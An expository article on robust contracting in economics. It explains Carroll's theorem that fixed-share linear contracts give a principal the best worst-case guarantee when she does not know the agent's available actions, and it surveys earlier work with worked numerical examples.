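# Robust contracting when the principal cannot know the agent's available actions

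## The problem of paying for results when actions are hidden

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party can use payments to get another to act in her interest. In its basic model, a principal offers a contract to an agent. The agent does the work and receives the pay, and the principal receives whatever the work produces. The two might be a firm and its salesperson, a client and her lawyer, or a board and its chief executive. The principal sees the results but not the agent's actions, so she can base pay only on results. Economists call the resulting conflict of interest moral hazard. Robust contracting studies the same problem when the principal also lacks a full list of the actions available to the agent.

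Carroll (2013), in *Robust Incentives for Effort*, considers a consultant whose client cannot observe how hard he tries, only whether he solves her problem or how good his solution is. More effort makes a good solution more likely, but he may get lucky without trying, or try hard and fail because the problem is difficult. A flat fee gives him no reason to try hard. A very large reward for success would, but it might cost her more than his effort is worth. She has to decide how his pay should vary with the result.

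Economists have worked on this question since about 1970. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) credits James Mirrlees with the first general treatment, in 1975, of how to motivate a worker whose actions are hidden. For most of the time since, theorists have assumed that the principal knows every action available to the agent, its cost to the agent and how likely it is to lead to each result.

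### Actions, technologies and contracts

Output, written y, is the money value to the principal of what the agent produces, and its lowest possible value is zero. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll 2015) models an action as a pair (F, c), where F is a probability distribution over output and c is the agent's cost, in money or effort. These are the only two features of an action that affect anyone's payoff. A week of cold calls and a week of lunches with old customers therefore count as the same action if they have the same cost to the salesperson and the same probability of producing each level of sales.

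The set of actions the agent can take is his technology, A. A contract is a rule w(y) that sets the payment for each observed output y. The simplest contract that rewards results is linear, w(y) = αy, which pays the agent a fixed share α of output. Adding a constant makes it affine. The principal first offers w, and the agent picks an action from A. An output y is then drawn from the action's distribution F, and the principal pays w(y). Her payoff is y − w(y), and his is w(y) − c.

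Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average payoffs and value a certain 50 the same as an even chance of 100 or nothing. The agent therefore picks the action with the highest expected pay minus cost. If two actions tie, he takes the one the principal prefers, which is a harmless assumption because a tiny extra payment would break the tie. The surplus of an action is its expected output minus the agent's cost, and this is the amount the two parties have to divide.

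The analysis that follows also assumes limited liability. The principal can never pay the agent less than a fixed minimum, normally zero, so she can withhold a bonus but not fine him. It is natural to suppose too that the agent can choose to do nothing, at no cost and with no output, so he never has to accept a loss.

### The best contract when the principal knows every action

Suppose for now that the principal knows A completely. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1983 how to find her best contract. For each action, she looks for the cheapest set of payments that would lead the agent to choose it. With finitely many outputs and actions, this is a linear program, a kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly. For some actions no such payments exist, because a mixture of other actions gives the same odds of each output at a lower cost to the agent. She then offers the contract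 for the action that would leave her the most after paying the agent.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) works through a small case that might describe a salesperson who can idle, work moderately or work hard.

| Action | Chance of output 0 | Chance of output 1 | Chance of output 7 | Cost | Expected output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
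| Idle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate work | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard work | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The principal wants the agent to work hard, but he is tempted to work only moderately. Output y has probability p(y) under hard work and q(y) under moderate work. If she promises one more unit of pay at output y, her expected cost under hard work rises by p(y), and the gap between his expected pay for hard and moderate work widens by p(y) − q(y). Each unit of expected cost therefore widens the gap by 1 − q(y)/p(y). This is largest where the likelihood ratio p(y)/q(y) is largest, so she should pay only for that output.

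In the table, the ratio is 5/3 at output 7 and 1/3 at output 1, where a payment would encourage moderate work. The principal therefore pays only at output 7. The expected gain in pay from working hard must cover the extra cost, so (5/6 − 1/2)t = 1, and the payment t is 3. The agent expects 2.5 in pay, which leaves him 0.5 after the cost of his work. The principal expects to keep 3.5, while no linear contract gives her more than 3.

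This result holds generally with two actions and finitely many outputs. The best contract for inducing the action that takes more effort pays only at the output that most strongly indicates effort, which is the one with the highest likelihood ratio. Holmström points out that this is odd, because the principal already knows that the agent works hard under this contract, yet she pays him as if she were a statistician inferring his effort from output. The likelihood ratio matters only because it measures how much incentive she gets for her money.

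### Selling the project to the agent

Hard work creates a surplus of 4, but the principal gets only 3.5 because limited liability prevents her from taking money from the agent. If she could, she would sell him the project for a fee of 4 and let him keep all the output. He would then choose hard work, since any increase in surplus would go to him, and he would break even on average. She would receive 4 regardless of output. This contract is w(y) = y − 4, so he would owe her 3 when output is 1.

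Selling the company to the agent works in any such setting if the agent is risk-neutral, but theorists regard this as a sign that the model has left something out, since salespeople do not usually buy the company. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, describe two standard ways to exclude the sale. The model can impose limited liability, or it can make the agent risk-averse, so that he would want a discount for carrying all the risk. The robust theory has mostly used limited liability.

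Without a floor on the agent's pay, there would be no robust contracting problem to study, because the principal could sell the output to the agent and her ignorance of his actions would no longer matter. In Carroll's argument, s₀ is the largest surplus among the actions she knows about, and she offers w(y) = y − s₀. The agent accepts, since a known action already lets him break even. If he has a better action that she doesn't know about, he uses it and keeps the gain. She gets s₀ whatever he does, and she could not have been sure of more.

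### Finely tuned pay and missing actions

With more actions the best contract can get strange. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, give an example with four actions, costing the agent 0, 1, 2 and 2.2, and six outputs. The best contract gets him to take the third action:

| Output | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment (approx.) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 |

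The best result, an output of 5.2, earns the agent nothing. It can occur only under the fourth action, which costs the agent 0.2 more than the third and adds just 0.1 to expected output, so the principal does not want to encourage that action. But a salesperson paid on this schedule, with sales of 5.2, could earn more by cancelling or hiding an order.

The schedule is also fragile. It leaves the agent indifferent among all four actions, each worth about 0.04 to him, and the principal relies on him to choose the one she prefers. If the three costly actions each cost him 0.05 more than she believed, he would take the free one, and her expected payoff would fall from 2.95 to just under 2.

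Pay can fall as output rises even when the numbers are not specially chosen. Holmström describes a case in which output is effort plus luck, and luck clusters around two levels, one for good times and one for bad. A fairly high output may then come from a lazy agent in good times and a lower one from a diligent agent in bad times, so the best contract pays more for the lower output.

The usual repair, which goes back to Robert Innes in 1990, is to assume that the agent can destroy output, so that only contracts whose pay never falls as output rises are worth considering. This adds an action that the first model left out. Holmström's own example of a sales bonus also involves an omitted action. A firm pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes a monthly target. A salesperson who can see near the end of the month that she will miss the target, or has already passed it, delays her remaining sales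 until the next month. The bonus may have been ideal for an agent who chooses one level of effort and sticks to it, but it does badly once she can watch her progress and adjust.

A theorist can add order-cancelling to the list of the agent's possible actions, then sales-shifting, and solve the problem again each time. The resulting contract will be designed for the longer list, but a principal in a real firm cannot know when the list is complete.

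### The guarantee

In robust contracting, the principal knows some of the agent's actions, which make up the known technology, A₀. At least one of them has a positive surplus, or she would have no reason to hire him. The agent knows the true technology, A, but the principal believes only that it contains A₀ and perhaps unknown actions, which may produce any distribution over output at any nonnegative cost.

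The principal also has no probabilities for what the technology A might be. A more conventional model would give her some and have her maximise her average payoff across the possible technologies. Carroll acknowledges an asymmetry here, since his model does assign probabilities to the outcomes of each action, and both parties agree on them. He suggests interpreting the risk within an action as coming from physical events, which may be fairly familiar, whereas a technology is too abstract for her to reason about in that way.

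Without probabilities she needs another standard for comparing contracts. Let V(w | A) be her expected payoff from contract w when the agent picks his best action from technology A. The guarantee of the contract is her payoff in the worst case over all technologies she thinks possible:

V(w) = inf V(w | A), over all A that contain A₀.

(The infimum, "inf", is the greatest lower bound. It replaces a minimum because the worst case may be approached but never reached. The agent's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to a tie, but at an exact tie he would choose the action the principal prefers.) Under the max-min criterion, the principal chooses the contract w with the highest guarantee, V(w). Theorists often picture an adversary called Nature, who sees the contract and then picks the technology that is worst for the principal. The criterion is contested, and there are alternatives.

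Not knowing the agent's available actions can reverse the textbook ranking of contracts. In the salesperson example, the contract that pays 3 at output 7 and nothing otherwise makes hard work worth 0.5 to him. Suppose he also has a free action, unknown to the principal, that gives output 7 with probability slightly above 1/6 and output 0 otherwise. That is worth slightly more than 0.5 to him, so he takes it, and the principal, who keeps 4 when output is 7, gets about 0.67 instead of the 3.5 she expected. Paying him half of output is worse for her when she knows all his actions, but it gives her a better guarantee when she doesn't. The known actions are worth 1 to him under that contract, so any action he prefers to them must pay him at least 1. Since she keeps as much as she pays, she also gets at least 1.

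Carroll's numerical example has only one known action, with expected output 90 and cost 10. Under a linear contract, the agent's expected pay is a share of expected output, so how output varies around 90 doesn't matter. In the benchmark case, there are no unknown actions, and the agent can only take the known action or do nothing. A share of 1/9 pays him 10 on average, which just covers his cost. The principal keeps the other 80, which is the entire surplus, so no contract could give her more.

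If the agent may have actions the principal doesn't know about, that same contract guarantees her nothing. The known action leaves him with zero after his cost, so he would switch to any action that gives him a positive expected payoff. For example, he would take a free action with expected output 0.9 that pays him 0.1, leaving her with 0.8. A free action with even lower expected output would also attract him.

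With a share of 1/3, the known action is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to the agent. He will switch only to an action worth at least 20 to him, so the principal must pay him at least 20. She keeps two units for every one she pays, so her guarantee is 40. By Carroll's 2015 theorem, no single contract of any shape guarantees her more. This protection lowers her profit if the agent has no other actions, because a share of 1/3 then leaves her 60, while a share of 1/9 would have left her 80.

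## Early arguments that fixed shares are robust, 1978 to 2013

Contracts that pay a fixed share of output are common, although textbook models tend to predict something more complicated. Long before Carroll's 2015 theorem, economists suspected that these contracts are common because they are robust. Four papers published between 1978 and 2013 derived a fixed share as the best contract, each from a different model. In each model, the principal knows more about the agent, or judges contracts by a less natural standard, than in Carroll's theorem.

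### A landlord who does not know her worker's costs

In *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information* (1977, published in a journal in 1978), Hurwicz and Shapiro consider a landlord and the sharecropper who works her land. She sees the harvest but not his effort, and she announces how much of each possible harvest he may keep. Luck plays no part in the model, so the sharecropper chooses the harvest y directly, at a cost to himself of ay². The landlord knows the form of this cost, but all she knows about a is that it is positive.

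If the worker keeps a share k of output y, he chooses y to maximise ky − ay², and so produces k/(2a). The landlord then gets k(1 − k)/(2a). This is largest at k = 1/2 for every value of a, so an even split is the landlord's best linear contract with any possible worker, and it gives her 1/(8a).

Nonlinear schedules are harder to rank because some beat the even split for certain values of a and lose to it for others. Comparing their worst cases doesn't help, because a worker with a very high a produces almost nothing under any schedule, so no schedule guarantees the landlord more than zero. Hurwicz and Shapiro instead divide her profit by the most she could have earned had she known a. That maximum is 1/(4a), the entire surplus when the worker produces 1/(2a). The even split always gives her exactly half of this maximum, and they prove that no other schedule guarantees as large a fraction,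 even if it has kinks and jumps.

The proof is short when the schedule w is smooth and every output is the best choice of some worker. A worker who chooses y must find that his pay for a little more output just matches the extra cost, so w′(y) = 2ay. If the schedule is to do at least as well as the even split, the landlord must keep at least 1/(8a) from him. Substituting for a turns this requirement into

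w′(y) × (1 − w(y)/y) ≥ 1/4.

The worker's average share is w(y)/y, and w′(y) is his share of the next unit. At very small outputs the two are equal, and k(1 − k) reaches 1/4 only at k = 1/2, so the schedule has to start at one half. The average share cannot fall after that, because the share of the next unit would then be below the average and the product would be less than 1/4. If the average ever rises above one half, the inequality requires the share of the next unit to stay above it by at least a fixed amount. The average then keeps rising until the worker receives more than the whole harvest, which the landlord would never allow.

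Earlier work had also judged rules by their worst case. Novikov (2026) recounts in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* that Yu. B. Germeier in Moscow published a theorem in 1971 on the best result a player can guarantee herself by announcing in advance how she will respond to each choice of the other player. Hurwicz and Shapiro cite a 1973 booklet by two of Germeier's students, Vatel and Ereshko, for models with a similar structure.

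The one-half share depends on the cost function. If the landlord knows that costs have the form ay³, the best share is 1/3, and for a known exponent β it is 1/β. The result also fails if the landlord knows a positive upper or lower bound on a, because some nonlinear schedule then does at least as well as the even split with every possible worker and better with some.

The argument for an even split still holds if the landlord also considers other cost functions, as long as marginal cost starts at zero and rises at a rate that never slows. Without that condition, an even split can perform badly. For example, suppose a worker can produce a small harvest at almost no cost, but each further unit costs him 0.6. Under an even split he stops at the small harvest, although every further unit is worth more than it costs. As the number of such units grows, the fraction of the possible surplus that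 the landlord gets approaches zero.

This landlord's ignorance is also very limited. If she learned of one action, with output 90 and cost 10 as in the running example, she could calculate a = 10/90² = 1/810 and, from that, the worker's cost of producing any amount. In Carroll's model, the principal can infer nothing about the other actions from a known one.

### The same incentive at every moment

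The second argument began with an awkward example from Mirrlees. Suppose output is effort plus normally distributed noise. The principal can pay a flat wage and punish the agent very severely if output falls below some extremely low level. A diligent agent's output almost never falls that low, so he bears little risk, and the principal gets nearly what she would if she could see his effort. Yet nobody pays people this way. Holmström (2018) notes in his Nobel lecture slides that a dynamic version of the problem invites gaming, much as the monthly sales bonus does. The agent will ease off once he is safely above the threshold.

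Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, modeled this. Output follows a Brownian motion, a path that moves randomly at every instant around an average rate of growth called the drift. The agent controls the drift through his effort and can change it at any time. He has constant absolute risk aversion, so he demands the same premium for bearing a given gamble whether he is rich or poor. The principal sees the whole path and could base pay on any feature of it, such as its lowest point or how fast it rose in the final week. Under the best contract, pay is a linear function of the path's endpoint alone.

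Holmström and Milgrom credit this partly to the agent's many possible strategies, which allow him to exploit any complicated scheme. Carroll disagrees and attributes the result to the model's stationarity, meaning that the problem is the same at every moment. Past luck changes the agent's wealth but not his attitude to risk, and effort is as costly and as productive as before. The best incentive is therefore the same whatever has happened so far. Each unit of growth then earns the same reward whenever it occurs, so total pay depends only on total growth.

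Gaming explains why Mirrlees's threat fails in the dynamic model, but it doesn't explain why the best replacement is linear. That also depends on stationarity. If effort became harder halfway through, and the agent kept all his strategies, the principal would want different rewards in the two halves, and pay would no longer depend on the endpoint alone.

The principal in this model also knows everything the agent can do. Suppose a drift of μ costs him kμ²/2 per unit of time, his risk aversion is r and the noise has variance σ². Given a share α, he chooses μ = α/k, and the best share is 1/(1 + rkσ²). To set this share, the principal needs to know his costs, his risk aversion and the variance of the noise. His pay also has no floor, so a risk-neutral agent (r = 0) would get a share of 1, which amounts to buying the project.

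Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, examined whether giving the same incentive everywhere is enough to justify linear pay under limited liability. Their agent sees a random shock to output before choosing his effort, and the principal knows only the shock's average and its lowest possible value. A contract that induces the same effort after every shock gives her the best guarantee. A linear contract does this but costs her more than necessary, because it pays for low outputs that an agent making the intended effort would never produce. She does better with a contract that pays nothing up to a certain output and a constant rate beyond it. If she also knows an upper limit on the shock, inducing constant effort is no longer best.

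Holmström and Milgrom thought that linear rules were probably popular because they are so robust, but that their own model did not make this point well. In a passage that Carroll quotes, they add that "we suspect that it cannot be made effectively in any traditional Bayesian model". A Bayesian principal assigns probabilities to everything she is unsure of, and her best contract is tuned to those probabilities, much as the strange schedules of the textbook model are tuned to the known actions. A contract that works well in many circumstances may be best for her under some set of probabilities, but in such a model she has no reason to want that breadth for its own sake.

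### An agent who can gamble with the output

Peter Diamond's argument is also Bayesian but much closer to the later theory. In *Managerial Incentives*, the working-paper version of a 1998 article, Diamond (1995) observes that managers choose between projects as well as how hard to work. A chief executive's effort may cost a few million to induce, while her choice of projects moves profits by billions. Any departure from proportional pay leads her to favour projects with lower expected profit. The best contract therefore approaches a linear one as the cost of effort shrinks relative to the profits at stake.

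This holds only if the manager can shift probability between outcomes in as many ways as the principal can vary the relative payments. If she has fewer ways to do so, several schedules lead her to choose the same project. The principal can then pick the one that induces effort most cheaply, which need not be close to linear.

Diamond's other result does not require the agent's cost of effort to be small. The agent is risk-neutral with limited liability, and he either works or does not. Each effort level has a fixed average output, and he can choose any distribution with that average at no extra cost, as though he could take any fair bet or buy any fair insurance policy. Diamond proves that no payment schedule induces effort at a lower cost to the principal than a linear one.

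A version of the running example shows why. Work produces 90 on average at a cost of 10, idleness produces 30 on average at no cost, and output can lie anywhere between 0 and 180. A share of 1/6 pays the agent 15 on average if he works and 5 if he doesn't, so the difference just covers his cost. No schedule that gets him to work can pay him less on average. Let P be his expected pay when he works under any such schedule. If he idles instead, then with probability 1/3 he can draw output from the distribution he would have chosen when working, and otherwise produce zero. This gives the required average of 30 and expected pay of at least P/3. Working therefore raises his expected pay by at most 2P/3. That increase must be at least 10 to cover his cost, so P is at least 15.

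A badly placed bonus costs more than the linear contract. Suppose the principal pays only when output is exactly 60. An idle agent can hit that target half the time with a gamble that yields either 0 or 60, and a working agent can hit it three quarters of the time with a gamble that yields either 60 or 180. The bonus must be 40 to make work worthwhile, so the principal expects to pay 30, twice as much as under the linear contract.

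A bonus can do just as well as the fixed share. Suppose the principal pays 30 for an output of 180 and nothing otherwise. The agent earns the bonus with probability 1/2 if he works and 1/6 if he idles, so working raises his expected pay by 10. The principal's expected payment is 15, the same as under the fixed share. Diamond acknowledges that many schedules tie in this way, so his model shows that linear pay is as good as any other schedule but doesn't explain why a principal would choose it over the bonus.

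The tie depends on the principal being certain that the agent can gamble. If he can't, and work always produces exactly 90, he will never earn a bonus that is paid only for 180, so he won't work. A share of 1/6 still pays him 15. Carroll points out more generally that uncertainty about which distributions are available can make the linear contract the only optimal one. He also considers Diamond's assumptions restrictive, because they allow exactly two effort levels and give every distribution with the same average the same cost.

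### A bound on profit from unknown actions

Sylvain Chassang's *Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (2013) drops the assumption that the principal knows what the agent can do. Its starting point is the calculation behind the guarantee of 40 in the running example, written out for any share α:

principal's expected profit ≥ (1 − α)/α × agent's payoff from his best known action.

In the running example, the even split from the sharecropping model gives a bound of only 35.

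Chassang mainly studies relationships that last for many periods, such as that between an investor and a money manager. The investor would like to pay the manager a fixed share of whatever he adds to her returns and charge him the same share of whatever he loses. The bound applies to this contract, but limited liability rules the contract out because the manager can't pay for the losses. Chassang instead keeps a running account of what the ideal contract would have paid. The investor adjusts both the manager's pay and the amount of money he controls so that the actual totals stay close to the ideal ones. A manager who loses money controls less of it until he has made up the loss. Over a long relationship, the average shortfall per period becomes small, and the investor doesn't need to know the process that generates returns.

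The bound shows that a linear contract is safe, but not that it is the safest. Chassang does prove that, for a certain class of environments, no contract has a better worst case than the best linear one. As Carroll explains, the possible surplus in that class can be arbitrarily small, which again makes the plain worst case useless, so Chassang measures profit as a fraction of the surplus, as Hurwicz and Shapiro had. For each contract, he finds an environment where that contract does no better than the linear bound, but he does not show how to turn a given nonlinear contract into a linear one that is at least as good.

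By 2013 there was no result for a principal who knows an arbitrary set of the agent's actions and wants the best guarantee of ordinary expected profit. Carroll published one in 2015 and remarked that, given how simple the mathematics was, it was surprising that nobody had found it much earlier.

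## Carroll's 2015 theorem and its proof

Carroll proved that no single contract gives the principal a higher guarantee than the best linear contract. The alternatives include bonuses, stepped or capped commissions, and schedules under which pay sometimes falls as output rises. A principal who picks her contract at random can sometimes get a higher guarantee.

The theorem applies to the model described earlier, in which both parties are risk-neutral, the agent has limited liability and the principal thinks every technology that contains A₀ is possible. Output must also have a maximum. Each technology must be a compact set, which roughly means that it includes its own limits, and pay must vary continuously with output, so that the agent always has a best action. Carroll notes that the argument also allows upward jumps in pay, such as a bonus for reaching a target.

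The theorem requires no other assumptions about A₀. The set may contain one action or many, costlier actions need not be more productive, and each action may have any distribution over output.

### The guarantee of a linear contract

Let U₀(w) be the most the agent can expect to earn from the known actions under contract w, after his costs. The true technology contains those actions, so whatever he chooses must be worth at least U₀(w) to him. His cost c is never negative, so his expected pay must be at least that high too:

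E[w(y)] ≥ E[w(y)] − c ≥ U₀(w).

This holds for every contract. Under a linear contract with share α, the principal also keeps (1 − α)y whenever she pays αy, so her profit is always (1 − α)/α times the payment. This gives the bound that Chassang also used, by which her expected profit is at least

(1 − α)/α × U₀(w).

In Carroll's numerical example, a share of 1/3 makes the known action worth 20 to the agent, so the bound is 2 × 20 = 40.

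An unknown action can bring her profit arbitrarily close to this bound of 40. Suppose the agent has a free unknown action with expected output 60. It pays him 20, which is what the known action is worth to him, so he breaks the tie by taking the known action, which the principal prefers. But if the free action's expected output is 60.3, it pays him 20.1 and he switches, leaving her with 40.2. Her profit approaches 40 as that expected output falls toward 60.

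The unknown action that is worst for the principal always costs the agent nothing. If it cost him 6, he would choose it only if his expected pay were at least 26. Expected output would then have to be at least 78, and the principal would get at least 52.

With a single known action, the guarantee can also be written as

(1 − α)(E[y] − c/α),

where E[y] and c are that action's expected output and cost. The agent can save at most c by switching to a cheaper action, so he will give up at most c in expected pay to do it. Since he gets only a share α of output, that means giving up as much as c/α of output. At a share of 1/3, he will sacrifice 30 units of output to save 10 in cost, and expected output falls from 90 to 60. At a share of 1/9, he will sacrifice all 90. If the principal knows several actions, her guarantee is the highest value the formula gives for any of them.

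Novikov explains the theorem by saying that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal, but this is guaranteed only when the action costs the agent at least as much as the known one. He would then switch only for higher pay, and higher pay means higher output. A cheaper action can reduce the principal's profit. For example, the free action above makes the agent slightly better off and reduces her profit from 60 to about 40. A linear contract limits her loss from such actions but does not prevent it.

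### A bonus that imitates the fixed share

Suppose the known action yields an output of 180 or 0 with equal chance. Instead of the 1/3 share, the principal considers a bonus of 60 for any output of at least 100. Bonus contracts like this one pay a fixed sum once output reaches a threshold. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, names them alongside linear contracts as forms that people use in a wide range of situations.

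If the agent takes the known action, both contracts pay him 60 when output is 180 and nothing when output is 0. He expects 30 in pay, or 20 after his cost, and the principal expects to keep 60. If she considered only the known action, she would have no reason to prefer one contract to the other.

Suppose the agent also has a free action that yields 100 with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise. Under the 1/3 share, this action is worth about 11 to him, so he ignores it. Under the bonus it is worth 20, the same as the known action, so he will switch if the probability is even slightly above 1/3. About a third of the time, the principal then gains 100 and pays 60, so her expected profit is only about 13.

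The bonus fails because an output of 100 earns the agent as much as an output of 180. Walton and Carroll (2022) describe the general problem in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*. They call a set of possible actions rich if, for any expected output the agent might produce, he might also be able to produce the same expected output in a way that pays him more. He can then exploit any departure from linearity, since only a linear contract pays him the same for all distributions with the same expected output.

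### The proof that no contract does better

Carroll's proof starts with an arbitrary contract w and constructs a linear contract whose guarantee is at least as high. The proof is easiest to follow with the contract drawn as a curve on a graph, with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis. For the bonus, the curve is at zero until output reaches 100, where it jumps to 60 and stays there.

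For any action, expected output and expected pay are the coordinates of an average of points on this curve. That average lies in the curve's convex hull, the region that a rubber band stretched around the curve would enclose. The agent will choose only actions whose expected pay is at least U₀(w), so the principal can ignore the part of the hull below that height. Her expected profit at any point is the horizontal coordinate minus the vertical one, and her worst case is the point Q in the rest of the hull where this difference is smallest.

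Nature can bring the principal arbitrarily close to Q by adding a single free action to the known technology. One is enough because the agent takes only one action. If he is indifferent between the new action and a known one, Nature shifts a tiny amount of the new action's probability to the output that pays him most, so that he strictly prefers it.

The expected pay at Q equals U₀(w). If it were higher, Nature could lower the principal's expected profit by mixing in a small chance of zero output, which brings her no profit, and the agent would still expect enough pay to choose the action. Q is therefore where a horizontal line at height U₀(w) meets the left edge of the hull. For the bonus, the left edge runs from the origin to the point with output 100 and pay 60. It reaches a height of 20 at an output of 33.3, which corresponds to the free action with a one-in-three chance of producing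 100.

(This step requires w to have a positive guarantee that is at least as high as the guarantee from paying nothing. Carroll can set other contracts aside because a linear contract beats them. A share close to 1 has a positive guarantee, and paying nothing is itself a linear contract with a share of zero.)

Since Q is on the edge of the hull, there is a straight line through Q, called a support line, with the whole hull on one side. Carroll uses the separating hyperplane theorem to prove that this line exists. By that theorem, a straight line can separate any two convex regions that do not overlap. One region represents the payoffs that the contract can produce. The other contains every pair of payoffs in which the agent gets more than U₀(w) and the principal gets less than her guarantee, V(w). The regions cannot overlap, because the principal never gets less than V(w) from an action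 that pays the agent enough to choose it.

The support line gives an inequality that holds at every output:

y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y),

where κ and λ are constants and λ is positive. At Q the two sides are equal on average, so V(w) = κ + λU₀(w). However complicated a contract is, its guarantee comes from a linear relation of this kind between the principal's profit and the agent's pay.

For the bonus, the support line is 0.6y, so κ is 0 and λ is 2/3. The guarantee is 2/3 × 20, or 13.3. At an output of 180, the principal keeps 120, far more than the 40 that the inequality requires. This extra profit does not raise her guarantee, because Nature can choose an action that never produces 180.

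Carroll's next step is to use the support line as a contract:

w′(y) = (y − κ)/(1 + λ).

This contract is affine, and it pays at least as much as w at every output because the curve never rises above the line. The known actions are therefore worth at least as much to the agent as before, so U₀(w′) ≥ U₀(w). The principal's profit is now κ + λw′(y) at every output, so her guarantee is at least κ + λU₀(w′). This is at least κ + λU₀(w), her guarantee under w.

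The principal can protect herself by paying more. In the example, this step replaces the bonus with a share of 3/5, which pays 108 instead of 60 for an output of 180. Her profit from the known action falls from 60 to 36. But the known action is now worth 44 to the agent, so he will not switch to anything worth less to him, and her guarantee rises from 13.3 to 29.3.

The last step is to remove the constant from the affine contract. The constant is the pay for zero output, so it cannot be negative. The agent receives it whatever he does, so removing it does not affect his choice, and the principal saves that amount. Suppose she pays half of the first 30 units of output and 3/10 of the rest. The support line is 6 + 0.3y, and dropping the 6 leaves a share of 3/10.

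The table shows how the guarantee changes at each step for these two contracts, with the 1/3 share for comparison.

| Contract | Value of the known action to the agent | Principal's profit if there are no unknown actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 60 for output of at least 100 | 20 | 60 | 13.3 |
| Share of 3/5 | 44 | 36 | 29.3 |
| Half of the first 30, then 3/10 | 20 | 60 | 26.7 |
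| 6 plus a share of 3/10 | 23 | 57 | 33.7 |
| Share of 3/10 | 17 | 63 | 39.7 |
| Share of 1/3 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The bonus, the falling commission and the 1/3 share are equivalent if the agent takes the known action, but their guarantees are very different.

For every contract, then, some linear contract guarantees the principal at least as much. The guarantee of a linear contract reaches a maximum at some share between 0 and 1, and no contract has a higher guarantee than the linear contract with that share. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter proof by linear-programming duality. Nature's search for the worst action is written as a linear program, and the solution to its dual gives κ and λ.

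Carroll also gives a direct proof, which he credits to Lucas Maestri. Given a contract w, let F₀ be the output distribution of the action the agent would choose if he had only the known ones. Let α be his expected pay under w divided by expected output, both calculated under F₀. For the bonus, α is 30/90, or 1/3. The proof shows that paying the agent a share α of output guarantees the principal at least as much as w does.

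Suppose the agent has an unknown action that he prefers under the share α, and that it produces less than F₀ on average. Nature can then build a new action with the same cost, which draws output from F₀ with some probability and otherwise produces nothing. Nature chooses the probability so that the new action has the same expected output as the unknown one. Under w, the new action pays the agent at least as much as the unknown action pays him under the share, so he takes it. The principal therefore keeps no more under w than she would have kept under the share.

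In the example, the worst case under the 1/3 share is a free action with expected output 60, which leaves the principal with an expected 40. Under the bonus, the matching action is a free one-in-three chance of 180, which also leaves the principal with an expected 40. The bonus therefore cannot guarantee more than the share it is modeled on, and the free action aimed at an output of 100 shows that it guarantees much less.

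Dütting and colleagues describe a general pattern for such proofs, in which the theorist finds, for any nonlinear contract, a possible technology under which that contract earns the principal no more than some linear contract guarantees. Carroll relies mainly on the support-line argument because it extends more easily to other settings. This argument also shows when only linear contracts are optimal.

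### Choosing the share

The principal still has to choose the share. With one known action, her guarantee is

(1 − α)(E[y] − c/α) = E[y] + c − αE[y] − c/α.

Raising the share increases αE[y], the agent's expected pay under the known action. It also reduces c/α, the amount of output he is willing to sacrifice to avoid the cost of that action. The product of these two terms is always cE[y], so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives the best share and its guarantee:

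α = √(c/E[y]), with guarantee (√E[y] − √c)².

In the running example, the best share is √(10/90), or 1/3. Both terms are then 30, and the guarantee is 100 − 60 = 40. Paying too little reduces the guarantee more than paying too much by the same amount. A share of 1/2, which is 1/6 above the best share, guarantees 35, while a share of 1/6, the same distance below it, guarantees 25.

With the best share α, the principal's guarantee is a fraction (1 − α)/(1 + α) of the known action's surplus, which is one half in the running example. If the known action costs almost nothing, the best share is close to zero and she can secure nearly the whole surplus. As the action's cost approaches the value of what it produces, the best share approaches 1, the surplus shrinks, and the fraction she can secure falls toward zero.

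Carroll warns against using the theorem to justify a shortcut in applied work. Economists often assume that the principal knows everything the agent can do, then consider only linear contracts to keep the mathematics manageable. The best linear contract under that assumption is generally not the one with the best guarantee. In the running example, the shortcut leads to the 1/9 share, which guarantees nothing.

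If the principal knows several actions, she calculates √E[y] − √c for each and sets the share for the action with the highest value. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, express the theorem's best guarantee as the largest value of (√E[y] − √c)² among the known actions.

This is not always the action with the largest surplus. Suppose the principal also knows of an action with expected output 160 and cost 40. Its surplus is 120, compared with 80 for the original action. Its best share is 1/2, which guarantees the principal (√160 − √40)² = 40, the same as the 1/3 share does. If the new action cost more than 40, the principal would do best with the 1/3 share, even though the new action could still have a much larger surplus. A high cost weakens the guarantee because the agent saves more by switching to a free action.

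The principal's best choice may even be to pay nothing. Kambhampati and colleagues give an example with two known actions. One has expected output 4 and cost 1, and the other is free and has expected output 5/4. The costly action has the larger surplus, but the best guarantee based on it is only (2 − 1)² = 1. If the principal pays nothing, the agent is indifferent among all his free actions and takes the one she prefers, so she gets at least 5/4.

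The tie-breaking rule matters only in this case. If the agent broke ties against the principal, paying him nothing would guarantee her nothing, but she could still guarantee almost 5/4 by offering a tiny share. For any positive share, the guarantee is the same under either rule.

### When every optimal contract is linear

Some nonlinear contracts can tie with the best linear one. In the bonus example, suppose the principal pays 60 only if output reaches a threshold T between 60 and 180. A free action with a one-in-three chance of producing T would earn the agent 20, the same as the known action, and leave the principal with T/3 − 20. Her guarantee is 13.3 when T is 100 and 40 when T is 180, so a bonus paid only for an output of 180 is as good as the 1/3 share.

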